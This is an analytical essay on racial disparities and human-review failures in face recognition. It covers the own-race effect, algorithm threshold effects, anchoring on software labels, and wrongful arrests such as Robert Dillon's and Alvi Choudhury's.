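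Other matching experiments have found a weaker effect. Ritchie, Cartledge and Kramer (2023), in *Investigating the other race effect*, tested 100 White and 95 Black residents of Britain on 40 pairs of photographs of foreign celebrities. Black participants had an average AUC of 0.87 for Black faces and 0.83 for White ones. White participants averaged 0.81 for both. Some earlier studies reviewed in the paper found the effect in only one group, or only for some kinds of pair. So the effect can occur without any demand on memory, but it is less dependable in matching tasks than in memory tasks. An agency would have to test its White reviewers to find out how much worse, if at all, they do on Black faces.

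### Experience and motivation

One explanation for the own-race effect is that people mostly grow up among faces of their own race and learn which features tell those faces apart. In a common version of this idea, each face is a point in a "face space". Own-race faces are spread out, while less familiar kinds of face are bunched together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Some of the best evidence comes from a study, described by Voss and colleagues, of Korean adults who had been adopted by White families. The adoptees recognised White faces better than Asian ones, while other Korean adults showed the opposite pattern. Meissner and Brigham cite a study in which White basketball fans recognised Black faces better than White non-fans did. This fits the explanation, since fans get a lot of practice at telling Black players apart.

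But the amount of contact people report having with another race only weakly predicts their own-race effect. In the 2001 review, it accounted for about 2% of the variability between participants. Töredi and colleagues report a similarly weak relationship in later reviews, including a review of contact by Singh, Mellinger and colleagues (2022), *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?* Stelter (2023) writes that many theories agree on the role of contact, but much of the evidence contradicts it. Questionnaires may measure contact badly, and childhood contact may matter more than later contact. Ritchie and colleagues cite research that found a benefit only from childhood contact.

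Their own result is also hard to reconcile with the experience account. Britain is about 85% White and 3.5% Black, so Black residents should have had far more practice with White faces than White residents with Black ones. Yet only the Black participants showed an own-race effect. The idea of a face space also has limited support. In *Judging the perceptual similarity of own- and other-race faces*, people's similarity ratings did not place own-race faces further apart than other-race faces.

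The rival explanation is that people put less effort into telling apart faces from outside their group. They notice the person's race but don't look for distinctive features, as they would with a face from their own group. On this account, lack of practice is not the main problem, and people could do better if they had a reason to.

A 2007 experiment supported this explanation. It divided faces of a single race into an in-group and an out-group, and participants remembered the in-group better. Ritchie and colleagues note that two later studies failed to replicate this. There is little evidence that prejudice causes the low effort. The 2001 review found no correlation between racial attitudes and memory for other-race faces (−0.01, from 14 samples). *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces* found a larger own-race effect in people with more implicit bias, but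 the sample was small and the result was only just statistically significant.

If people made less effort with other-race faces, they would probably spend less time on them. Wang and colleagues found no consistent difference in time. They also found that people who did well on own-race faces tended to do well on other-race faces, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62 in the matching task. They take this as evidence that people use the same process for both kinds of face. The correlation is weaker evidence than the timing, because if low motivation lowered everyone's scores on other-race faces by about the same amount, the people who were best at own-race faces would still be best at the others.

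Töredi and colleagues argue that members of racial minorities often show little or no own-race effect because they see majority faces all the time. But minorities also have more to lose by confusing those faces, for example if most police officers and employers belong to the majority. Both explanations predict the same result, so this finding doesn't show which is right either.

Experiments that control what people learn can provide better evidence. In *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026) invented "alien" races with computer-generated faces. Some participants learned the names of 25 faces from one race and learned to say whether faces belonged to another. Afterwards, they were better at recognising new faces from the race whose members they had learned to name than from the race they had learned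 only to categorise.

No participant had any experience with these races before the study, so training alone can produce something like the own-race effect. The result also suggests why the amount of contact with another race predicts so little, since someone might see hundreds of faces of that race every day without needing to know who they are. On this account, which combines the two explanations, people acquire the habit of categorising through experience, and the habit impairs recognition. The evidence comes from a conference poster about artificial faces and doesn't show how much of the real effect arises this way.

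### Familiarity matters more

The own-race effect is easy to exaggerate. Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (*Two Factors in Face Recognition*, 2021) compared it with the effect of already knowing the face. Black and White students in Britain studied photographs of celebrities and unknown people of both races, then took a memory test.

| | Own-race hits | Other-race hits | Own-race false alarms | Other-race false alarms | Own-race *d′* | Other-race *d′* |
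|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar faces | 91% | 89% | 5% | 9% | 3.13 | 2.87 |
| Unfamiliar faces | 68% | 63% | 6% | 9% | 2.19 | 1.92 |

Familiarity raised *d′* by about 0.94, and shared race raised it by about 0.26. The gap is wider in variance explained, with familiarity accounting for 33% and shared race for 3%. The criterion did not differ by race, and participants studied faces of both races for equally long, which is more evidence against a simple difference in effort.

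Participants expected race to matter more than it did. They guessed that 79% of people of the same race as a face would answer correctly, compared with 65% of people of a different race. The true figures were 88% and 84%. The study phase and the test used the same photograph of each face, so participants could succeed by remembering the picture rather than recognising the face.

Police officers and border guards usually compare the faces of strangers, and strangers of one's own race are still much harder to recognise than familiar people of another race. Choosing reviewers of the same race as the suspect would therefore leave most of the difficulty in place.

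### How algorithms acquire race differences

A face recognition algorithm can be more accurate for some racial groups than for others. Its developers train a network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person get similar templates and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. If few of those people are Black, the network learns less about how to tell Black faces apart, and two Black strangers may get more similar templates than two White strangers do. This resembles the experience explanation for people, and the history of the technology provides evidence for the parallel.

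In 2011 P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues published a test of algorithms that companies and laboratories had submitted to a NIST evaluation in 2006. They combined algorithms from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" system, and algorithms from China, Japan and Korea into an "East Asian" one. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Yavuzcan and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. The Western system was more accurate on White faces and the East Asian system on East Asian faces. People had a small own-race effect on a selection of the same faces, while both systems got much worse on the faces of the other group. People were also more accurate than the systems in every condition, but that result is now out of date because the study predates deep learning.

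Unbalanced training data does not always produce a measurable difference in accuracy between races. Ritchie and colleagues tested a network that its developers had trained on almost three million photographs, in which 85% of the people were White. They found no significant difference between its accuracy on Black and White faces and called it equally accurate on both. But they used only 40 identities, and the observed difference was half a standard deviation, so the test was too small to rule out a real gap.

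Using one threshold for everybody is another source of race differences in error rates. Suppose the similarity scores of pairs of strangers follow a bell curve in each of two groups, but the curve for group B lies half a standard deviation higher. A larger share of the pairs in group B will then score above the threshold and be wrongly declared matches.

| Threshold | False matches in group A | False matches in group B | Ratio |
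|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,000 per million | about 4,800 per million | 4.8 |
| Higher | 1 per million | about 11 per million | 11 |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. A vendor could accurately report that false matches have almost disappeared, even if a critic is also right that the disparity has more than doubled. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the rates, but the software would then have to sort people by race before comparing them.

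The AUC can hide this problem. If an algorithm scores every true match above every pair of strangers within each group, its AUC is perfect for both groups. But if all of group B's scores are higher, a threshold that suits group A could still produce false matches in group B.

The choice of test pairs also matters. If testers pair strangers at random, many pairs will differ in sex, age or race, and almost any algorithm will reject them. Pairs matched on these traits are harder to tell apart and closer to what a police search returns, because a search picks out people who resemble the suspect.

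NIST's 2019 evaluation of 189 algorithms found race differences in nearly all of them, though the groups with more errors varied. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for White faces. Algorithms developed in Asia generally had no such gap between Asian and White faces, which again suggests that training data is part of the cause.

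In British tests, racial differences in errors depended on the algorithm and its threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested the older software used to search the Police National Database, and the results became public in December 2025. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the test database wrongly returned someone for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects combined very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). The planned replacement, an Idemia algorithm, made no errors at some thresholds in the same laboratory's test, so it had no racial difference in errors there, but one could appear with worse images.

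### People and machines on the same faces

Jeckeln and colleagues compared people with current algorithms on difficult pairs of faces. They used ArcFace, an open-source algorithm from 2019, to search a large collection of frontal photographs for strangers who looked alike and for pictures of the same person that looked different. This gave them 83 pairs, and they kept the 20 that people found hardest, 10 of Black faces and 10 of White faces.

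| | AUC, Black faces | AUC, White faces |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants (median) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| White participants (median) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ArcFace | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Inception-ResNet, another open-source algorithm | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Systems from Idemia and Rank One Computing | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 105 participants did only somewhat better than guessing, while the two commercial systems made no errors. The researchers chose the pairs partly because people got them wrong, so the results understate how accurate people are in general. They also chose pairs that were about equally hard for both groups, so the small race differences among participants are little evidence for or against an own-race effect. ArcFace scores far below 0.5 because the researchers chose pairs it got wrong.

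Still, the two best systems made no errors on these 20 pairs, even where people and ArcFace did, so a reviewer would have had nothing to correct. The Inception-ResNet result is a reason not to generalise from this. That network made no errors on ten White pairs but did clearly worse on ten Black ones, so two algorithms that look equally good on White faces may need very different amounts of supervision.

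### Whether people and algorithms fail on the same faces

If a reviewer and an algorithm confuse the same pairs of strangers, the reviewer will approve most of the algorithm's false matches, even if both are accurate on ordinary pairs.

People and algorithms tend to judge the same faces to be alike. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared the judgements of 4,000 people with those of commercial and open-source algorithms, using 329 standardised photographs. According to *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, a summary by the University of Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute, the level of agreement depended on the participant's race and skill and on the race of the face. People who were naturally good at recognising faces matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15% more often than others did. The algorithms often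 gave different results from each other, and they were less accurate for races that were scarce in their training data.

*AlignFace* (2026) collected 8,880 ratings of how alike faces look and found that White and Asian participants judged faces from their own group differently from faces of the other group. It concludes that no single measure of similarity fits everybody.

However, general agreement does not show that people and algorithms make the same mistakes, because two judges who are both usually right must usually agree. Shared accuracy may be why skilled people agree more with good algorithms and, if so, would make them better reviewers. The important measure is how accurately people judge the pairs an algorithm gets wrong.

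Edakoth and colleagues tested this using false matches from four commercial algorithms. Reviewers saw only the faces, not the algorithms' decisions. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would pass only a lenient threshold, but 21% of those that would pass a much stricter one. The pairs of strangers that the algorithms scored as most alike also looked more alike to people, though the overlap was far from complete and varied by algorithm. At the strict setting, reviewers' *d′* was 1.44 on pairs from one algorithm and 1.06 on pairs from another, although the two algorithms were about equally accurate on their own.

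Race could make the overlap worse. Suppose an algorithm makes 10 false matches among White people and 100 among the same number of Asian people, and White reviewers check all of them. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, White participants wrongly accepted 21% of the pairs of White strangers and 37% of the pairs of Asian strangers. At those rates, the reviewers would accept about 2 of the false matches among White people and 37 of those among Asian people. Review would remove most of the errors in both groups, but the ratio of Asian to White false matches would rise from 10:1 to almost 18:1.

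This calculation assumes that reviewers are as accurate on the algorithm's false matches as on the pairs in an ordinary experiment. Whether that is true depends on how often the reviewers and the algorithm confuse the same faces.

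## How an algorithm's answer changes a judgement about two faces

The volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues judged each pair of faces without knowing what the algorithm had decided. Police officers usually know, because they are looking at a candidate the software selected, often with a score beside his photograph. Experiments show that this knowledge changes people's answers, but it is less clear whether it changes what they see.

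### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number or answer seen beforehand, even one that carries no information. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

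Automation bias, which Mosier and Skitka found in pilots, means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It depends on trust in the machine, whereas anchoring occurred even when the number came from a wheel of fortune, which nobody had any reason to trust. An officer who reads "93% match" could be subject to both biases.

Facts about the case can also distort a comparison. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, call this contextual bias. They describe a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, though neither fact affects whether two prints match.

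### Seeing differently or giving way

Suppose an officer is unsure whether two photographs show the same man, but says they do after learning that software matched them. The officer's perception may have changed, so that the faces now look more alike because the officer has started to notice the features they share. Or the faces may look the same as before, and the officer has deferred to the software, having decided that it is probably right.

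An officer who defers to the software can tell a court that the identification rests on it, but an officer whose perception the software has changed will sincerely report having checked and confirmed the match. The two effects may also need different remedies. Information about the software's error rate gives people a reason to defer less, but it might not change how a face looks to someone who already knows the score. If it doesn't, agencies might have to hide the score until the officer has recorded a first judgement.

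Several kinds of evidence could help tell the two apart. Deferring is a choice, so people should be able to stop when an experimenter asks them to ignore the advice. How much they defer should also depend on how much they trust the source.

Similarity ratings can also help show whether advice changes how people see two faces or only what they decide. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, found a strong link between how similar two faces look and how accurately people match them, and concluded that people base their decisions on similarity. If advice changes perception, it should therefore change both ratings and decisions, whereas people who merely defer to it could change their decisions but not their ratings. But people can also adjust their ratings to fit the advice without seeing the faces differently.

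A change in criterion (*c*) cannot show whether a label has changed how people perceive two faces. Suppose a label saying "same person" makes every pair look more alike by some fixed amount. People will then say "same" more often, both for pairs that show one person and for pairs that show two. The same happens if the faces look no different but people require less similarity before saying "same". In both cases, *c* falls by the same amount and sensitivity (*d′*) does not change. A lower *d′* could, however, show that labels distract people from the faces.

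### Labels that people tried to ignore

Officers at some airports supervise automatic passport gates and are supposed to catch the gates' mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this job in three experiments, each with 30 students. Each student saw 210 pairs of faces, of which 195 showed the same person and 15 showed two different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved.

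The experimenters asked participants in the first experiment to ignore the labels. They asked those in the second to check each pair carefully, because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Instruction | Pairs showing | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | One person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
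| Check carefully | One person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

People who tried to ignore the labels were still 8 or 9 percentage points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was right, so at least part of the effect was not deliberate. The gap was about twice as large among people whose task was to check the labels, which suggests that deliberate deference added to it. However, the difference between the two experiments in accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs fell just short of statistical significance.

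In the third experiment, the labels contained no errors for the first two-thirds of the task, and participants got feedback on their answers during the first third. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, they lowered accuracy by 25 points on pairs showing the same person and by 39 points on pairs showing different people. This result fits the idea that trust in a source increases deference. The design also resembles real work more closely, since a passport officer may see many correct decisions before the first mistake. But the 39-point figure is shaky because it depends on only 30 answers, as each participant saw just one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the final third.

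In the second experiment, participants rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" labels, so they did not follow the labels blindly. The labels helped overall because most of them were right. When the figures in the table are weighted by the number of pairs, participants were right about 79% of the time with a "same" or "different" label and 74% with an unresolved one.

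### Labels from people and from computers

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether a computer's answer sways people more than a person's, as it should if trust in machines explains the effect. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and left out 33 who gave wrong answers about pairs of celebrity faces that were meant to be easy. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs, half of which showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or a human reviewer.

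The experimenters labelled each pair "same" for half of the volunteers and "different" for the other half. The labels therefore gave no information about whether the faces matched, and any difference between the two halves' answers was due to the label. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from −3 ("absolutely certain these are different people") to 3 ("absolutely certain this is the same person"). The table counts any answer above zero as "same".

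| Label | "Same" answers to pairs showing one person | "Same" answers to pairs showing two people | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted people's criterion by 0.22, making them more likely to say "same" after a "same" label. Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% because the shift helped on some pairs and hurt on others.

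Howard and colleagues also used *d′* to test an earlier suggestion that labels do harm by drawing attention away from the faces. They found no clear drop in *d′* and rejected that explanation. But the estimates are imprecise, and the lower figure of 1.24 for pairs labelled "same" is compatible with a modest loss.

A label had almost the same effect whether it came from a computer or a human reviewer. A computer's label changed the share of "same" answers by 5.8 percentage points for pairs showing one person and 8.7 points for pairs showing two, compared with 5.2 and 8.3 points for a human reviewer's label. Yet 18% of the volunteers who answered a question about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those who answered about computers. So the label's influence does not seem to depend on special trust in machines. Anchoring fits this result better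 than automation bias does, though people may also assume that any earlier verdict has some value.

The results may reflect a small change in everybody's judgement, but a few people copying the label would produce nearly the same table. Suppose volunteers copied the label on 7% of the pairs and ignored it on the rest. With the "same" label, they would have answered "same" to 72% of the pairs showing one person and 25% of those showing two people. With the "different" label, the figures would have been 65% and 18%. All four are within about a percentage point of the real results.

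The ratings count somewhat against copying. They were 0.39 points higher on average after a "same" label than after a "different" one. If 7% of the answers were copies, the copiers would have needed an average rating of about 2.8 in the label's direction, close to absolute certainty every time. It is more likely that many people moved a little. (The paper describes the influence of the labels as a full step on the scale, but that applies to answers near the middle.)

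### Harder faces and stated error rates

Advice should influence people more when the faces give them less information. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues used a similar test but covered the lower half of one face in each pair with a digital mask. This first study had 150 participants. In a second study, with 497 participants, they also told some people that the algorithm was 65% accurate and others that it was 95% accurate, although the labels were right only half the time.

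The table compares answers to pairs with a "same" label and pairs with a "different" label.

| Faces and information | Extra "same" answers, one person | Extra "same" answers, two people | Shift in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 7 points | 5 points | 0.21 |
| Mask | 7 points | 20 points | 0.45 |
| Mask, "65% accurate" | 7 points | 5 points | 0.16 |
| Mask, "95% accurate" | 6 points | 11 points | 0.25 |

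Masks more than doubled the influence of the labels. The increase came from pairs showing two different people, where 33% of participants said "same" when the label was "same", but only 13% did when it was "different". A police search tends to produce this kind of error because the software returns strangers who resemble the suspect, and a surveillance image can hide as much of a face as a mask does.

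Participants did not notice that masks made the task harder. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but in the first study their average confidence was 1.88 out of 3 both with and without masks. An officer's certainty about a poor image may therefore be an unreliable guide to whether the officer is right.

Surprisingly, even people who were told the algorithm was 95% accurate followed it less than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. Those told nothing may have assumed it was nearly perfect, or the mention of errors may have made the others look harder at the faces. The two groups took part in different studies, however, so they may have differed in other ways.

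A shift in the criterion is not a mistake in itself, because good advice ought to change people's minds. If an algorithm is right with probability *p* and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the ideal gap between the criteria for the two labels is

2 × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *d′*

With a *d′* of about 1, as in the second study, the ideal shift is 1.2 for an algorithm that is 65% accurate and 5.9 for one that is 95% accurate. The actual shifts were 0.16 and 0.25. Barragan and colleagues asked participants afterwards how accurate the algorithm was, and most gave answers consistent with the figure they had seen. They relied on the labels far too little given what they believed, but because the labels were random, they should not have relied on them at all.

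The effect of the algorithm's answer looks more like anchoring than deliberate deference. The answer's pull is weak, whereas people who deliberately defer to a source they consider 95% accurate should follow it nearly always. The pull also persists when people try to ignore it, and grows when the evidence is poor. But the stated accuracy made some difference, so people also seem to weigh the source to some extent.

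### Confidence scores and criminal records

Real software often gives an officer several candidates, with a score for each and sometimes details from police files. Stewart and Kukucka recreated this with 149 American adults recruited online. They had excluded seven others who guessed the purpose of the study. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance image from a real criminal investigation with photographs of three lookalikes, none of whom was the person in the image. They rated each man's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked the one they thought had committed the crime, or "none of them".

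In one task, about an armed robbery, the experimenters randomly assigned the three men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, also about a robbery, they randomly assigned each man one of three backgrounds: past convictions for similar crimes, being already in prison at the time of the robbery, and past service in the US Coast Guard.

| Information beside the photograph | Average similarity rating | Times picked as the robber |
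|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 38 of 110 (35%) |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 37 of 110 (34%) |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 43 of 84 (51%) |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 22 of 84 (26%) |
| Coast Guard | 3.14 | 19 of 84 (23%) |

The scores changed how similar participants said the men looked, but not which man they picked. If participants had deferred to the software, they would have picked the man with the score of 98. If the scores had changed how they saw the faces, their picks should have changed too. A possible reason for the mismatch is that the software's score and the participants' ratings both measure similarity, so participants could easily anchor their ratings on the score. When they then had to accuse someone, they may have gone back to comparing the faces.

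The faces appeared in random order, but the man shown first always had the 98 and the man shown last always had the 84, so some of the decline in the ratings could come from the order rather than the scores. With only 110 picks, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect of the scores on identifications.

Fingerprint research suggests that an algorithm's answer could change a person's judgement about two faces. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which researchers secretly shuffled the ranked lists that software produces for fingerprint examiners. The professional examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, so expertise does not guarantee protection from this effect.

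The note about past crimes had a large effect on identifications, but it raised the similarity rating by only 0.39 points compared with the Coast Guard note, and the overall effect of background on the ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants may have reasoned that a man with convictions for robbery was more likely to have committed this one, which is an inference about guilt rather than a perception of a face. The inference is not absurd, but it becomes dangerous when a prosecutor presents the criminal record and the officer's "match" as separate evidence, because the record then counts twice.

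Twenty-two people picked the man who was in prison, even though that should have given him a perfect alibi. Many of them probably noticed the word "prison" but missed the dates. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a later quiz of six statements about what they had seen. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so more attentive participants might have reacted more strongly to the information.

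This experiment does not show that a criminal record sways people more than a score does. The men were all White in the task with scores and all Black in the task with backgrounds, and 69% of the participants were White. The own-race effect may have made the task with backgrounds harder for the White participants, and difficult judgements are easier to sway. Each task also used one suspect and the same three lookalikes throughout, so the difference could come from those particular faces.

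Participants also made worrying errors that the scores did not cause. In the task with scores, 74% accused an innocent man, as did 57% in the task with backgrounds. The right answer in both tasks was "None of them", as it is in any police search when the culprit is not in the database.

### From a search to a warrant

Robert Dillon's case shows how such an error can get through several checks. His lawyers describe the sequence of events in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which is one side's account but quotes the police's notes and warrant application.

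The incident took place on 2 November 2023. The next day, an officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on the restaurant's computer screen. The lawyers believe the sheriff's office later put these photographs, in which the suspect's face is partly in shadow and turned away, through the software. On 15 December a sergeant there replied, and the investigating officer recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers believe the reply did not include the number of other candidates the search had returned.

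The officer phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls the officer saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was "convinced" it was him. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. If Dillon's memory is accurate, the officer compared the faces himself, but only after reading that they matched.

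In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. The manager had been busy on the night of the incident and had not seen everything that happened between the man and the child, but she described the man as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". CBS News reports that the lawyers allege nobody showed photographs to the child.

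The police also had evidence against the identification. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county around the time of the incident, and he lived more than 300 miles away, so he was unlikely to be a regular at the restaurant. The warrant application left out both facts. It said that the manager had picked the same man the sergeant had identified with face recognition, so the two identifications seemed to support each other. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months after the arrest, once Dillon's lawyer had shown that he was at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU sues after facial recognition falsely identifies Florida man* (2026).

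The police department already had a written rule that face recognition results were "strictly investigative leads". But the rule did not define independent evidence, so an officer who had made his own comparison and found a witness could believe he had followed it.

It is also uncertain which algorithm made the error. The original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named FACES, a system run by another Florida sheriff. The amended version says only that the Jacksonville office had access to FACES among other systems, and no longer lists that sheriff as a defendant.

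### Why the witness adds little

A witness's choice is useful evidence if the witness is much more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent one)

Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 10 before the lineup, a probability of about 9%. A witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 5% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, that multiplies the odds by 12, to 12 to 10, and raises the probability of guilt to about 55%.

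Now suppose software selected the innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, and the witness picks him 30% of the time. The choice only doubles the odds, to 2 to 10, and the probability of guilt is 17%. The same figures in numbers of people are:

| Type of innocent suspect | Guilty suspects picked, of 100 | Innocent suspects picked, of 1,000 | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
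| No special resemblance | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Selected for resemblance | 60 | 300 | 17% |

Suppose a lineup of six photographs doesn't include the culprit, but 30% of witnesses pick somebody anyway. If all six men resemble the culprit equally, about 5% of witnesses would pick each one. If one man is a lookalike and the others are not, nearly all of the 30% could pick him. These percentages are invented, but a real lineup could produce them.

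Police normally choose the other five photographs, called fillers, to resemble the suspect. Dillon's lawyers argue that this makes the problem worse. The software picks a suspect who resembles the culprit, and the fillers resemble only the suspect, so the suspect will usually be the closest match to the culprit. Police could instead use fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. That would protect an innocent lookalike, but it would make a guilty suspect harder to pick out.

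The officer's comparison is also weak evidence, and the algorithm's advice makes it weaker. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers who saw no label said "same" to 70% of the pairs showing one person and 19% of those showing two, so a "same" answer multiplied the odds that the pair showed one person by 3.7. After a "same" label, the rates were 72% and 25%, and the answer multiplied the odds by only 2.9. In the first study by Barragan and colleagues, a "same" answer after a "same" label multiplied the odds by 1.8 with masks.

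Suppose the odds of guilt are again 1 to 10 after the search. An officer who has seen the software's answer says "same", which multiplies the odds by 2.9, and a witness then picks the lookalike, which multiplies them by 2. The probability of guilt is now about 37%. A judge who assumed that the suspect had no special resemblance to the culprit would multiply by 12 instead of 2 and get 78%. Even 37% is probably too high, because the officer and the witness are both reacting to the same resemblance, so an error by one makes an error by the other more likely.

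Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face avoids this problem. The man at the restaurant collected an order he had apparently placed online, so there may have been a payment record or a phone number. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for either.

### An arrest without a witness

Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton, England, on 7 January 2026. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Another force, Thames Valley Police, had used software that matched him with footage of the burglar, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Choudhury waited in a cell for Thames Valley officers to question him, as Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes, and was released after nearly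 ten hours.

Eastern Eye reports that the software came from the German company Cognitec and that British police use it for about 25,000 searches a month against 19 million mugshots. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the older software for the Police National Database made far more false matches for Asian subjects than for White ones at a low threshold. Gould (2026) reports in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners had said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

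No witness picked Choudhury out of a lineup, so the main safeguard was the police's own comparison. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He also says officers laughed at how little he resembled the suspect (BBC, *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*). Thames Valley Police apologised for the arrest but said racial profiling had not influenced it.

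The age of the photograph may be one reason for the difference. The journalist Michael Slavin reports that the police had kept Choudhury's mugshot from 2021, when they arrested him after somebody assaulted him on a night out. Officers who compared the footage with that picture saw him about five years younger than he was at his later arrest. With a recent photograph, they might have noticed the mistake before going to his home.

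### How many wrongful arrests

Published counts of these arrests differ because they cover different periods and kinds of cases. Dillon's lawyers count 15 in the United States, consistent with the "over a dozen" reported by CBS News. The lawyers say that in more than half of these cases, a witness wrongly picked the lookalike found by the software from a set of photographs.

The *First Amended Complaint* names 13 people besides Dillon whose arrests it describes as wrongful. It also mentions Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. Lynch said the software had picked the wrong man, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge it. Counting Lynch and Dillon as well brings the number to 15, though the lawyers may have reached their total another way.

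The complaint's list of names omits at least two other American cases. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that Jason Killinger was arrested in Reno after a match by a casino's system. A list of errors in police searches might leave out his case for that reason. Adding these two to the names in the complaint gives 17 if Lynch is counted and 16 if he is not. Choudhury's arrest belongs in a count for Britain.

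The true number is probably higher, since cases can take years to emerge. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police, but the case became public only in April 2026. People may never learn that software led the police to them, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a long wait in jail may never appear on such a list. The wait can last six months, as it did for Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee detained over bank thefts in North Dakota, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

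These totals are not error rates. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to Dillon's original complaint, so the known wrongful arrests are a tiny share of all searches, but most searches do not lead to an arrest. To measure how often officers stop the software's mistakes, researchers would need to know how many false candidates officers saw and how many they rejected.

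## Failing to tell good advice from bad in face matching

In an experiment, researchers know which of the software's answers are wrong, so they can count how many wrong answers people catch and how many right ones they reject. Together, these counts measure discrimination, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Trust is how readily a person follows advice of either kind.

### Why trust is not enough

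Signal detection theory distinguishes trust in the software from discrimination, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an officer has to pick out the software's mistakes. Rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Trust works like the criterion, because an officer who trusts the software more will reject fewer answers of both kinds, while discrimination corresponds to sensitivity.

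Take again the 1,000 pairs judged by a person who is right 75% of the time and an algorithm that is right 90% of the time. The formula for joint accuracy gives these results:

| Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Pairs right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 810 |
| 80% | 80% | 870 |
| 100% | 100% | 900 |
| 80% | 20% | 915 |

In the first three rows, more trust moves the pair closer to the algorithm's 900 but can never take it past 900. The pair in the last row passes 900 because the person resists most of the wrong advice.

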